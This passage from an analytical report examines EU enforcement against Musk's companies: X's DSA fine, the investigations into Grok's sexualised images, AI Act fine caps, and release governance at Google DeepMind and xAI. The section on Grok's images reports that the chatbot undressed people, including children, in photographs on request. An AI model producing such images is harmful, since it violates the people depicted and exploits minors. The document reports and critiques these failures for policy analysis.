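In 2024 the Commission's initial position included SpaceX in the provider, along with Musk's tunnelling and brain-implant companies. The final decision left SpaceX out, so the Commission can't collect the €120 million from it. SpaceX would be easier to include for a new offence, because it now owns all of X.AI Holdings. Reuters reported in February that keeping xAI as a subsidiary helped to insulate SpaceX from investigations into X. That protection is doubtful if the European courts accept the Commission's reasoning.

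SpaceX could reasonably argue that the cap on a fine for the period before it bought xAI should depend on xAI's own turnover. The EU's Court of Justice applied that rule to an acquired company in a 2014 case about the fastener maker YKK, and many of Grok's sexualised images date from before SpaceX bought xAI. The Commission could answer that YKK had bought an unrelated company, whereas Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI throughout.

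The courts have not yet ruled on the Commission's approach. X.AI Holdings LLC, the company that emerged from the February mergers, sued two weeks later to annul the decision. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company argues that the single-unit doctrine doesn't apply to the DSA and that nobody misused the corporate form. It also objects to paying for a period before it was incorporated. This objection seems fairly strong, because the infringements began in August 2023 and X.AI Holdings became X's parent only in March 2025.

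X changed its conduct before the court ruled. In July 2026 the EU accepted its proposed remedies for breaches covered by the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Each day a breach continues can cost up to 5% of average daily turnover. Based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $2.6 million a day, or $935 million over a year.

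SpaceX could afford even the larger cap of $1.12 billion, which is about six days of the AI segment's capital spending at its third-quarter rate. The cap will rise if the Commission decides a case in 2027, because it will then be based on 2026 revenue, which includes the rent that Anthropic and Google pay for chips.

### The investigations of Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation about two weeks before the EU did, according to Reuters (2026). X said in January that it had taken steps to stop its Grok account from editing images of real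 people to show them in revealing clothing.

The Commission opened its case on January 26. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In February, French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for questioning. Associated Press (2026) reported that Britain's data privacy regulator was also investigating.

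Ireland's data protection authority began a "large-scale inquiry" on February 17, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes*. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or $748 million on SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The Court of Justice ruled in *ILVA* (2025) that this cap is based on the turnover of the whole economic unit. SpaceX therefore has less room to dispute a group-wide cap here than under the DSA, although it could still argue about timing.

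On December 3, 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, Vergnolle still described it as undecided. The progress of the British, French and Irish inquiries is less clear. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best approach when regulators could enforce existing ones more vigorously.

X's paperwork, as she describes it, is the clearest example of neither part of a group taking responsibility for safety. X has filed three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X and Grok's developer were separate companies with the same owner at the time. X might argue that a social network's risk report need not cover Grok's separate app, but that argument is very weak for the version that answers users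 on X itself.

According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. This shows that common ownership doesn't ensure that anyone checks how one company's product behaves on another's platform. It isn't evidence about SpaceX as a parent, because SpaceX didn't own the lab yet.

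### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act regulates the model as well as the platform. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be $561 million for SpaceX and more than $12 billion for Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion that year.

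These sums assume that the parent's revenue counts. That is less certain than under the DSA because the AI Act, unlike the DSA, doesn't take its definition of turnover from merger law. But the Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model and markets it under its own name. If SpaceX itself now develops and sells Grok, it is the provider, and the Commission can act against it directly rather than through a subsidiary.

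A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Google signed all of it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter commit to deciding which executives are responsible for each systemic risk, which board or committee oversees them, and who checks the work independently, and to providing enough staff and money for these jobs. The code doesn't require the overseers to be independent of a parent company, so a lab could follow it closely and still have its owner settle every dispute.

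### Who can stop a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, staff must write a safety case for a model that reaches one of these levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google can make the model generally available only after a governance body accepts it.

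An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, listed three review councils. They were the lab's AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg led that year, the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. One or more of them could do the review, so no single council had a guaranteed veto. All three consist of people who work for Google, and Pichai could overrule them or rewrite the framework.

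What counts as a release also matters. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labelling the early version experimental, and published its first safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international promise to be transparent. An early test with few users is a good way to find faults, but a test open to everyone exposes the public to much the same risks as a launch.

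xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, depended more on numerical limits. It provided for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but no separate council to approve a release. A model could go out if it answered fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, for example about biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single answer may be useless, but the limit looks loose for information that could help to kill a lot of people.

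SpaceX has since replaced xAI's directors and officers, and Jimmy Ba, the co-founder responsible for safety, has left. A risk owner who wants to delay Grok now has to persuade Musk, who runs the lab, the parent company and the social network that would carry the product.

| | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review in the 2025 framework | Councils in the lab and at Google | Employees named as risk owners |
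| Who runs the lab | Kavukcuoglu | Musk |
| Whom that person answers to | Pichai, who is responsible for Alphabet's profits | A board that Musk's votes control |
| Effect of the 2026 reorganisation | Hassabis gave up running Gemini and kept an advisory role | SpaceX took over the appointment of xAI's officers |

At both companies, the person who decides on a release also has commercial targets or answers to somebody who does. Google had this problem before the August change, because Hassabis answered to Pichai.

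Before the 2026 changes, outside reviewers had rated Google's arrangements well above xAI's. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked eight experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. On the American four-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31, Google DeepMind 2.08, xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass people.

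The experts relied largely on public documents and companies' own answers, so the index partly measures openness, and a lab could lose marks for careful work it keeps secret. The scores don't support a simple rule about parent companies. Google and Meta both have enormous resources, yet they scored 0.98 points apart, while Google was only 0.59 behind Anthropic. The xAI score describes the lab just before SpaceX bought it, so it is a useful baseline for judging the new owner.

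### More to lose, more places to hide

A large parent can afford security engineers, lawyers and testers that a young lab can't, and it has other businesses to protect. SpaceX sells Starlink in all three countries that temporarily banned Grok. If a government there threatened Starlink's licence over the next scandal, SpaceX would have a much stronger reason to fix Grok than xAI had alone. A larger company also has more to lose in fines, since the same breach of the AI Act could cost Alphabet about 21 times as much as SpaceX.

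However, a parent with more to lose may spend its money and influence resisting the regulator. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months. The first concerned gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

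Congress has helped too. The House Judiciary Committee obtained the Commission's decision by subpoena and published it in January as part of a campaign against the DSA, as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) describe in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*. The Commission did not publish it until May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), so the early release also let outsiders examine the reasoning sooner. This support probably owes more to Musk's political connections than to SpaceX's size, but few independent labs could expect anything similar.

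A corporate group also gives people more ways to pass responsibility to someone else. X's risk managers can treat Grok as the lab's product, while the lab treats harmful posts as X's problem. At Google, a researcher worried about a model might have to convince a council in the lab, a second at headquarters, and Kavukcuoglu. Several reviewers can catch mistakes that one would miss, but each may assume that another has done the difficult part.

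Large fines on the whole group give the parent a reason to care about safety, but the parent still has to find out about a danger in time and put somebody in charge of it. Financial reporting offers a possible model. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, so Musk and Johnsen now do this for SpaceX. SB 53 requires a safety framework but no personal certificate. If it required one from the parent's chief executive, Musk and Pichai would each have to certify that their company had followed its own safety rules.
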